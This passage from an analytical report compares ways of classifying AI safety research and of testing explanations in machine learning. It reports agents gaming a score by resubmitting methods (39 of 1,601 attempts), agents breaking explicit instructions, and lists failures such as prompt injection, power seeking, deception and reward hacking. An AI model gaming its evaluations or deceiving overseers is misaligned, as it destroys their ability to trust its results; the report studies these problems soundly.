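A few papers met that standard. Oren Etzioni traced the success of PRODIGY/EBL, a program that learned by explaining its own solutions, to parts of a problem that have non-recursive explanations, meaning ones that don't refer back to themselves. He then built a version of a standard puzzle without those parts, and the program did worse on it. A second program that extracted the non-recursive explanations directly did as well as the original on an existing set of problems.

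Steven Minton and colleagues studied a neural network that was unexpectedly good at problems in which many choices must satisfy a set of constraints. They ran experiments to find out why, and used what they learned to build an algorithm for scheduling jobs that included space shuttle payloads. They also derived a formula relating the algorithm's chance of making a mistake to measurable features of the problem. Their paper contains both a claim about understanding and a claim about technique, each with its own evidence.

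Cohen wanted more work of this kind. He proposed a cycle in which researchers model how a design should behave in a given environment, build it, test the model's predictions, explain the surprises and generalise. None of the 150 papers reported every step. Matt Ginsberg, another AI researcher, objected that building AI systems was like medieval chemistry, in which no design would turn lead into gold until somebody invented nuclear physics. Cohen answered that the field needs both formal models and working systems, and that each helps to improve the other. This doesn't quite address Ginsberg's point about which should come first.

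The survey's appendix also weakens Cohen's suggestion that having a model helps researchers form expectations. Papers that presented only algorithms showed expectations more often (11 of 36) than those that presented models, with or without algorithms (12 of 68). The algorithm-only papers also account for most of the demonstrations in the model-centred group. These researchers may have relied on models published by others, which the form didn't record. Still, the label "model-centred" covers some researchers who tested a great deal and others who tested almost nothing. Cohen combined them because they used similar kinds of examples, and warned that nobody had checked whether a second reader would code the papers the same way.

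### What 383 safety papers rest on

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to sort AI safety papers by evidence. They asked which risks the peer-reviewed literature addresses and what remedies it proposes, partly to test the popular idea that AI safety is mainly about preventing human extinction. Kasirzadeh argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a Tech Policy Press article, that this idea sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's unreliable systems.

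They searched two large indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus. To match, a paper needed a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates. Snowball sampling, which follows citations from papers already known to be relevant, started with 11 papers and added 117 more.

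Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 383, about one in seven. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI algorithms as a motivation, or had results that applied only to one narrow domain.

They coded the papers inductively, developing the categories while reading instead of fixing them beforehand. They added their own keywords to the author-supplied ones, revised the list as they went, and then sorted the papers by keyword, which gave ten categories of method.

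| Category | Papers | Share | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied algorithm | 115 | 30.0% | Classifiers that tolerate noise or attack; unlearning |
| Simulated agents | 86 | 22.5% | Safer reinforcement learning, tested in simulation |
| Analysis framework | 48 | 12.5% | Benchmarks, datasets, ways of finding weaknesses |
| Theoretical algorithm | 34 | 8.9% | Algorithms with proofs |
| Theoretical framework | 24 | 6.3% | Formal definitions, mathematics of rational agents |
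| Design framework | 21 | 5.5% | Procedures for setting safety requirements |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 21 | 5.5% | Studies of how networks reach their outputs |
| Philosophical | 15 | 3.9% | Value alignment, responsibility, legal personhood |
| Literature review | 12 | 3.1% | Surveys of known and hypothetical problems |
| Real-world testing | 7 | 1.8% | Physical robots |

More than half of the papers are in the first two categories. The theoretical algorithms, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh round up to about 10% of the papers, usually come with a proof that errors stay below some bound or that the system never breaks a constraint, but many of these papers include no experiment. Researchers test the applied algorithms but often can't guarantee anything about them.

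A keyword count can't show what kind of evidence a paper rests on. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, measured the field's growth by searching databases for topics such as interpretability and safe exploration, without reading all the papers. They could show that interpretability research was growing fast, but not whether the papers contained proofs, experiments or opinions.

### A rule for theoretical and applied work

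In addition to the ten categories, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classify each paper as theoretical or applied. A paper is theoretical if its main conclusions come from theoretical analysis, mathematical proof, philosophical argument, a literature review, or a conceptual framework that nobody has validated empirically. It is applied if its conclusions come from empirical evidence.

They also recorded whether each paper proposed a concrete algorithm. Only 15 of 64 theoretical papers did, compared with 102 of 127 applied papers. They interpret this as a trend in which theory supplies frameworks and recommendations, and applied work builds and tests algorithms. However, these counts cover only 191 papers, half of those in the review. According to the chart's note, some papers appear more than once, but that would raise the total, so it can't explain the shortfall. This unexplained gap is a reason for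 some caution about the trend.

Even these counts include 40 exceptions to the trend. Fifteen papers are theoretical but propose an algorithm, like the proof-based techniques in the two-by-two table earlier in this report, and 25 are applied but propose no algorithm. Each of those 25 might explain something or only measure it, and the rule does not distinguish between these cases.

Mechanistic interpretability shows the problem with the word "applied". One paper in that category, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, studies small networks that learned a form of clock arithmetic. The networks first memorised their training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Nanda's team worked out the algorithm the networks had learned and used it to track how the change came about. The paper offers an explanation and makes no system safer, but it counts as applied research under the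 rule because it rests on experiments. Under the OECD's definitions, it would probably be basic research.

A paper that offers an explanation can also be classified as an algorithm. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label. They supported this with experiments, and the argument is best known as an explanation of why such attacks work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the paper as an example of an applied algorithm.

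Debate is hard to classify for a different reason. Irving, Christiano and Amodei gave a proof and also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The review lists their paper under simulated agents, next to work on learning from human feedback. That listing describes the subject fairly, but it doesn't show how much of the case for debate depends on the proof.

The rule's theoretical category includes work with very different levels of support. A theorem's conclusion is certain if its assumptions hold. An untested checklist has hardly any support, and a literature review is only as well supported as the studies it summarises, many of which may be experiments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's own paper is hard to place because it is a literature review, which the rule counts as theoretical, but its conclusions come from counting 383 papers, which the rule counts as applied.

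The rule is still useful for telling whether the authors collected data to support their main conclusion. "Empirical" and "non-empirical" would be better names for the two classes, because "applied" suggests that somebody can use the result, which the rule doesn't test.

### Whether the counts make AI safety a kind of engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is "an organic evolution of traditional technological safety research". They point to the many papers that build and test algorithms, and they match most of the work they reviewed to older safety work. For example, they compare simulated agents to flight simulators, and the study of a network's internals to the testing protocols of safety engineers. They want the field to present itself this way, partly to attract more people and funding, but they don't want researchers to stop studying existential risk.

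Their data do support the narrower claim that peer-reviewed safety research, at least up to late 2023, is not mostly about extinction. The most common risk is noise and outliers in data, with 110 papers. "Undesirable behaviour", which includes agents that tamper with their own reward signal as well as arguments about malevolent superintelligence, has 20.

The larger conclusion doesn't follow from the categories. Building algorithms is engineering in a broad sense, but, as Vincenti pointed out, engineers aren't the only people who collect data. Some of the reviewed papers use the distinctive methods of safety engineering, including several on safety verification and on setting requirements, but they are spread across the analysis and design frameworks and aren't counted separately. Analogies can't support the conclusion either, because a reader could find one for almost any distribution of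 papers. Only seven papers involve real-world testing, which is central to engineering, yet Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count those seven as further evidence of continuity.

The selection of papers also favoured the conclusion. A paper had to be motivated by the need for safe AI algorithms, so unsurprisingly most of the selected papers proposed algorithms. The search would also have found many papers from statistics and control theory, where "robust" is a standard term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed most preprints and all the discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the more speculative work appears. However, they also removed papers tied to a single domain, some of which were presumably ordinary engineering.

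### Model, method, metric and tool

Software engineers often sort papers by what they contribute. The scheme comes from *Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Petersen, Feldt and colleagues, 2008), which describes how to map a research field by counting the publications in each category. *Guidelines for conducting systematic mapping studies in software engineering* (Petersen, Vakkalanka and Kuzniarz, 2015) contrasts such maps with systematic reviews, which gather and combine evidence. By this distinction, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh produced a map, since they counted proposed remedies without assessing how well each one works.

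Inam, Hata and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study on Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Implement Safety*, applied the scheme to papers on a neighbouring subject, the use of AI and communication networks to make things such as vehicles and factories safer. They define the categories as follows:

- A model presents information or abstractions for others to use.
- A method is a general concept or a detailed working procedure that deals with a specific concern.
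- A metric is a way to measure some property.
- A tool is a piece of software or a prototype.
- An "open item" is anything else.

A paper can have more than one label. These definitions would sort the safety papers roughly as shown below, though some placements are debatable.

| Kind of paper | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's category | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A tested defence against adversarial inputs | Applied algorithm | Method |
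| A training procedure with a proof that it respects a constraint | Theoretical algorithm | Method |
| An account of the algorithm inside a small network | Mechanistic interpretability | Model |
| A mathematical analysis of agents that resist correction | Theoretical framework | Model |
| A new benchmark for safe exploration | Analysis framework | Metric, perhaps also tool |
| A survey of the literature | Literature review | Open item |

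This classification doesn't depend on the evidence. The tested defence and the proven procedure both count as methods, and the laboratory study of a network and the mathematics of agents both count as models. This is much closer to the distinction between understanding and technique. A new method or tool usually comes with a claim to advance technique, and a model often comes with a claim to advance understanding, although Inam and colleagues' definition of a model would also include an abstraction that helps with design but explains nothing.

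Reassigning each of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's categories as a whole gives a rough estimate. If the three categories of algorithms and agents, the design frameworks and the real-world tests all count as methods, then methods make up 263 of the 383 papers, or 69%. Theoretical frameworks, interpretability and philosophy would supply 60 models, or 16%. Some papers, including the one by Ilyas and colleagues, would be sorted differently from the rest of their category, but probably not enough to change the overall picture. Most of this literature offers techniques, whichever scheme a reader uses.

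The scheme has no obvious place for a finding. A paper that runs an existing deception test and reports that a new chatbot deceives people in 4% of conversations makes none of the scheme's four types of contribution, although a paper introducing the test would contribute a metric. The finding would have to be an open item, along with literature reviews. This gap may not matter much in software engineering, where researchers mostly propose things for others to use. In AI safety, the scheme would leave out many measurement claims, as well as experiments that reveal a surprising behaviour without explaining it.

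Inam and colleagues record the evidence separately, under "research type". Validation research tests a new technique in experiments, prototypes or simulations before anyone uses it in practice. Evaluation research studies a technique already in use. Solution proposals, conceptual proposals, reports of experience and opinion papers each have their own type. A safety filter tested on a benchmark and the same filter studied in a working product would both be methods, but the first would be validation research and the second evaluation research. Under Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's rule, both would be applied. Proofs fit the research types badly because the definition of validation research mentions only experiments, prototypes and simulations. A coder who used this scheme for AI safety would have to add a type for proofs.

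## Sorting research by how its results can be checked

The evidence in a paper doesn't determine how well other people can check its conclusion. A paper full of measurements may draw a conclusion that no measurement could overturn, so it can be harder to check than an essay that has no data but makes testable predictions. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the tools people have for evaluating it. He asks which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI systems, and he thinks this depends heavily on whether people could tell good results from bad ones.

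### Metrics, experiments and argument

Carlsmith calls research "number-go-up" work when people judge it mainly by whether some precise measure improved. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Research on making AI more capable has many measures like this. Alignment research sometimes does too, for instance when developers try to reduce how often a model flatters its users.

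In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. These questions are less clear-cut, but further experiments keep narrowing the range of reasonable answers. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because people are fairly good at checking proofs. He also includes much of alignment research, which he considers unusually well placed because researchers can manipulate a model's behaviour and internals directly and run experiments at computer speed.

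People can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. In alignment, they include overall safety strategies, early arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and attempts to define agency formally, as in agent foundations. A conceptual question may still have a factual answer. For example, a forecast about 2040 will turn out right or wrong, but nobody can look up the outcome when deciding whether to rely on the forecast.

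Most of these examples fit easily into a table with the two kinds of claim.

| How people check it | Understanding claim | Technique claim |
|---|---|---|
| A metric | Few or none | A training method that makes a model flatter users less often |
| Experiment or proof | An account of the internal steps by which a model works backwards to a false answer | A finding that short-sighted training reduces cheating |
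| Thought and argument | A formal definition of agency | The original proposal for debate |

Number-go-up work nearly always produces technique claims, because technique claims report better scores. But technique claims also appear in all the other rows. Measurement claims contain numbers too, but they mostly belong to normal science, because the researchers are trying to get the number right rather than make it go up.

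Debate is another example of why the labels should apply to individual claims. Carlsmith lists the 2018 paper as conceptual research, yet anyone with the training can check its proof about PSPACE. In 2018, they could not check whether debate would let people supervise very capable systems. By his definition, the PSPACE result is normal science and the claim about supervision is conceptual research.

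The category a piece of research belongs to can also change over time. Carlsmith calls research conceptual only if no test is available by the time people have to evaluate it, and researchers can now run experiments on debate. Work can also move from normal science to number-go-up. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak model's supervision could bring out the abilities of a stronger one, which Carlsmith counts as normal science. They devised a measure of success too, so others could try to raise it. By 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues could set AI agents to work on the problem, and they report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

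### Carlsmith's argument about automation

Carlsmith first sets aside the possibility that AI systems are secretly working against the people using them. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the alignment research that people need in order to build superintelligence safely is conceptual.
2. People have a weaker record of reaching agreement on conceptual work than on normal science.
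3. To automate research safely, people must be able to tell whether its results are good. Otherwise they may train AI systems to play to the evaluators' biases.
4. Conceptual alignment research is therefore likely to be harder to automate safely than empirical alignment research.
5. Automated empirical research can help with the rest, because AI systems could use it to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work.

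Carlsmith assumes the first premise but says that some common arguments for it are inconclusive. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. If he is wrong about that, people might need AI help with conceptual research before they have an AI system they trust to do it.

The second premise seems right about philosophy, where disagreements last for centuries, though Carlsmith allows that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. But agreement in normal science can also be slow. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions,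 and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This is a problem for anyone who needs quick verdicts on a large number of papers from an automated laboratory, but it doesn't refute Carlsmith, whose claim is about what scientists agree on after years of further experiments.

For the last step, Carlsmith suggests several experiments. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people who missed the mistakes to catch them. They could also test a model's forecasts on events that happened after its training data ends. In each case the researchers know the answer, and they hope a method that works there will also work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

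Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this hope is the weak point. Their team is at the UK AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate. They point out that people can't directly check how well AI systems do on the hard tasks, so they would have to predict it. Training on human approval may also remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. And results from many copies of one model are likely to share flaws, so a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. They conclude that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system tried to sabotage it.

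I would put less weight on step 4 than on step 3, and Carlsmith himself is unsure about it.

 He finds current models decent at philosophy, and philosophical work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

### Objections to the three categories

One reader of the essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement, and gave an example from neuroscience. Published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals range from roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds, and repeating the experiments would only reproduce the disagreement. The reader thought one group had measured something else, apparently the time the chemical takes to clear the gap between cells, and assumed it was the same as reabsorption. Noticing such an assumption takes thought, and the reader suspected that some empirical alignment papers contain similar mistakes.

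Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that his categories depend on the tools for evaluating a result, not the thinking that produced it. Once someone suggests that the two experiments measured different things, other scientists can test the suggestion. By the same reasoning, relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough but not conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

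The reader answered that people can often verify a missing idea once an AI system names it, but can't verify an assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this problem would make AI systems hard to use in many sciences, so it was no special reason for pessimism about alignment. That is a fair reply about automation, but the difficulty remains for someone judging a claim of understanding. An experiment that rules out every rival explanation anyone has thought of can't show that there are no others.

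Another reader thought the three categories were a distraction and a single scale from easy to hard to verify would be enough. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but wanted to keep track of what makes verification easier, chiefly experiments and formal methods. His categories are also easier to apply, because two people can usually agree on whether an experiment or a proof could settle a claim, but might place the same claim at quite different points on a scale.

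Bowkis and colleagues rate tasks by how clear the criteria are and how reliable human judgement is. For example, it is hard to write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily. They worry about tasks that have unclear criteria and that people also tend to misjudge. They include deciding whether a test result is evidence about a system's alignment, so even alignment research that aims to improve a score depends on a judgement that no score can check.

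### Ten failures with a score

Two studies from the summer of 2026 show what AI agents did with and without a metric. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten alignment failures to reduce, each with its own set of benchmarks. The version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which describes the results less well.

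| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Says, under pressure, what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
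| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw.

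For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed three quarters of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 average about 0.57 but have a geometric mean of 0.4. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

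Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not been trying to improve on. The selected methods reduced the failures in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations to draw out a model's bad behaviour, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks matter because a method can raise a score without changing the behaviour behind it. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

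For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%, but the second figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%. For three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and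 scored above zero. An untested idea could score zero on this metric by failing to improve just one benchmark.

Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas were useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one established approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

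The agents produced claims about technique but little understanding. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper giving the motivation for its method. An AI monitor checked that this paper matched the code, but no one had to show that the method worked for the reason proposed.

The agents could also cheat on the metric. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 itself did the final review of suspected cheating, and it might share some of the agents' blind spots.

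In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tried something closer to ordinary research. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet published, gave each to an agent, and asked researchers who had written the submissions to review the results. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments.

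One question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, before the correct answers are available. The instructions also called for an explanation of why the alarm should work for this kind of model in particular, so a good paper would have needed both a technique claim and an understanding claim.

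The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, weak contributions and nearly unreadable writing. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thought its results came from choices the agent had made after the fact. The alarm paper's agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and found that none worked well. Viet Nguyen called it "a huge leap" to conclude from this, as the agent did, that no such signal could.

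The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to their computing environment and hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests and rarely returned to them. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. They broke explicit instructions, such as the page limit, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

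Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same problems, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them all. But two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team also disclose a possible bias, which is that some of them were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

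### Comparing the two studies

The same model did well in one study and badly in the other. The metric may explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Chen and colleagues reported the best of many short attempts, and their agents had to beat people who had worked for a day without testing anything. Kirgis and colleagues judged a single long project for each question, and their agents had to meet the standard of a leading conference on questions that the reviewers had studied for months. The results could look the same if agents were simply better at short tasks than at long ones. A cleaner experiment would give all the agents the same problem and the same amount of time, but show a running score to only half of them.

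The rejected papers bear on Carlsmith's argument. The questions in both papers belong to normal science, since experiments could test the answers. The checking seems to have gone well, as the human reviewers were confident and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Recognising bad work may be necessary for automating research, but it wasn't enough here, because the agents still failed to produce good research. Since both papers were poor, the study also can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

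Neither study tested conceptual research, the part that worries Carlsmith most. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and the benchmarks before the agents started, so the agents never had to decide whether a deception benchmark measures deception.

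## Testing a claim to better understanding

Most claims to better understanding have no score attached, so readers need other ways to tell whether an explanation is right. Batch normalisation, a method for training neural networks, is a useful first case because researchers kept using it after its original explanation was challenged.

### Batch normalisation

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Training adjusts all the layers together, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it change. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that it hinders training. Their remedy, batch normalisation, rescales the values inside the network to a mean of zero and a variance of one over each small batch of training examples. Networks that used it trained faster and more reliably, and within a few years most deep-learning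 models included it.

Ioffe and Szegedy had made a technique claim and an understanding claim, and the success of the technique made their explanation of why it worked look established. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, objected that this explanation was speculation. Ioffe and Szegedy had not specified how to measure internal covariate shift, so nobody could check whether batch normalisation reduced it. Another paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train.

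Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation separately from the technique. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. In the third version, they added random noise after each normalisation layer and changed the noise at every training step, which restored the instability that normalisation was supposed to remove.

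| Version | Stability of the layers' inputs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Slightly less stable than with batch normalisation | Slowest |
| Batch normalisation | Most stable, by a small margin | Fast |
| Batch normalisation plus noise | Least stable | Almost as fast |

If batch normalisation helped by making the inputs stable, the noisy network should have lost the benefit. The experiment shows that batch normalisation can help without stabilising the inputs. It doesn't show that unstable inputs are harmless, because the same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

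Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of the shift that is closer to what training does. They measured how much a layer's gradient (the direction in which training would adjust it) changes after training updates the earlier layers. Networks with batch normalisation had about as much of this shift as plain ones, and often more.

Their own explanation was that batch normalisation smooths the loss landscape, the surface that shows how a network's error depends on its parameters. They argued that the gradient then remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. Other researchers have looked for different or deeper causes. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, a 2018 paper, suggests that some of the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length and direction of a layer's weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations*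 (2020), a thesis, describes an account in which the smoothing itself results from a preference for shallower paths through the network early in training.

### What counts as a gain in understanding

Philosophers of science disagree about what progress consists of, and this history looks different depending on whose account is used. Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that progress is the accumulation of knowledge. For this, as Finnur Dellsén explains in his survey *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts*, scientists must come to believe something true and have evidence that justifies the belief. Larry Laudan held that science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, by the standards of the researchers' own tradition. Dellsén himself argues in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* that science progresses when scientists grasp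 how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world.

| Step in the history | Bird: knowledge | Dellsén: understanding | Laudan: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers accept the 2015 explanation | No gain | No gain | Gain |
| The noise experiment, taken alone | Gain | Little or none | Loss |
| The smoothness explanation, if correct and well supported | Gain | Gain | Gain |

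The noise experiment counts differently under all three. Researchers learned that batch normalisation doesn't depend on stable inputs, which is new knowledge. But they still couldn't say why it works, so by Dellsén's standard they gained at most some ability to predict which networks would train well. For anyone who had accepted the 2015 explanation, the experiment reopened a solved problem. The first row depends on the 2015 explanation being wrong, as the experiment suggests. It covers only the explanation, because everyone agrees that researchers learned something when they found that the technique worked.

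Laudan's standard is too weak for judging claims of understanding because it doesn't require explanations to be true. Bird's example is Nicole d'Oresme, a medieval scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory of how the blood did this would have solved a problem by Oresme's own standards, even though goat's blood doesn't split diamonds. Laudan had defended this decades earlier, arguing that a standard requiring truth can't be applied because nobody has access to the truth. That is a good reason to hold explanations tentatively, but researchers can still find out that one is wrong, as they did with goat's blood.

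Dellsén's account better describes what a team claims when it says it has explained something. It also allows for simplification. The ideal gas model leaves out collisions between molecules, yet it correctly explains much of how real gases behave because the collisions make no difference to that behaviour. Similarly, an explanation of one behaviour of a language model can leave out most of the network and still be correct. But Dellsén doesn't think understanding requires justification, and readers need some justification before they accept a paper's explanation, so Bird's account is more useful for deciding when to believe the claim.

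Dellsén also argues that collecting raw data sometimes promotes progress without itself being progress. This supports treating measurement claims separately, since a failure rate may help someone find an explanation later.

### Prediction, intervention and simpler explanations

The easiest way to test an explanation is to check whether it predicts cases that weren't used to build it. If batch normalisation improved training by keeping each layer's inputs stable, other ways of rescaling a network's values should have failed when they left those inputs unstable. Santurkar and colleagues tried several methods that made the inputs shift even more than they do in a plain network, and all of them improved training about as much as batch normalisation. These methods also smoothed the loss landscape, as the rival explanation predicts.

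Prediction alone can't establish a cause. Dellsén says that someone who uses a barometer to predict changes in the weather has partial understanding. But moving the barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. The next test is therefore to change the proposed cause and see whether the effect changes too, as Santurkar and colleagues did by adding noise.

Interventions on neural networks can mislead when a network has several ways of producing the same behaviour. Someone might disable the part that normally does a job, see no change because another part takes over, and wrongly conclude that the first part had no role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this redundancy as one of the field's deepest problems, because it lets several incompatible explanations fit the same results. Batch normalisation might likewise have helped both by stabilising inputs and by smoothing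 the loss landscape, in which case removing the stability would have done little harm to training. The noise experiment can't rule this out, but the measurements of the shift make it less likely, since they suggest that batch normalisation wasn't reducing the shift.

An intervention doesn't have to involve a model's internals. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Its developers found the root causes by informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit. An explanation in terms of training can be correct and useful without identifying a circuit. But when developers change several things at once, a successful fix doesn't show which change mattered.

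When an explanation predicts well and holds up under intervention, the remaining rival explanations are often more mundane. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of language models whose designers credited their better scores to new architectures. Gábor Melis and colleagues later showed that the gains came from better tuning of the training settings, and that a well-tuned version of a 1997 design did best. Another team found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions on a reading comprehension test. A high score on that test was therefore weak evidence that a program could follow a whole passage.

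### Controls in which there is nothing to find

Even a careful comparison of explanations can go wrong if the method for finding them produces convincing results whatever it is applied to. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests, which produces some false positives by chance.

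*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similar demonstration, using a language model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the untrained model's internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard statistical correction would remove those correlations. A result can also be well above chance but no better than the same method gets from a random network. Such results are harder to catch, because only a comparison with a random network would reveal the problem.

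Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made that comparison for image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the classifier's decision, and researchers had often judged such maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues ran two controls:

- They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back.
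- They shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new pictures it could only guess.

A map that shows what a network has learned should change in both cases. Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM did change. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps after the team had randomised every layer. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures. People had apparently found the maps convincing because they traced the object's outline.

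Some other methods showed why judging by eye is risky. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers. But the map also marks whether each part of the picture counts for or against the decision. When the team included this in the comparison, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they began randomising layers.

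*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the pictures as well as the method. Each picture in the study contained more than one object, and only one of them determined the correct label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, gave a visibly different map for a random network and passed the test. Presumably, when a picture has one prominent object, a good map and a mere outline look much alike. So failing the original control is a reason to distrust a method on that kind of picture, but it doesn't prove that the method never works. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

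### Random transformers

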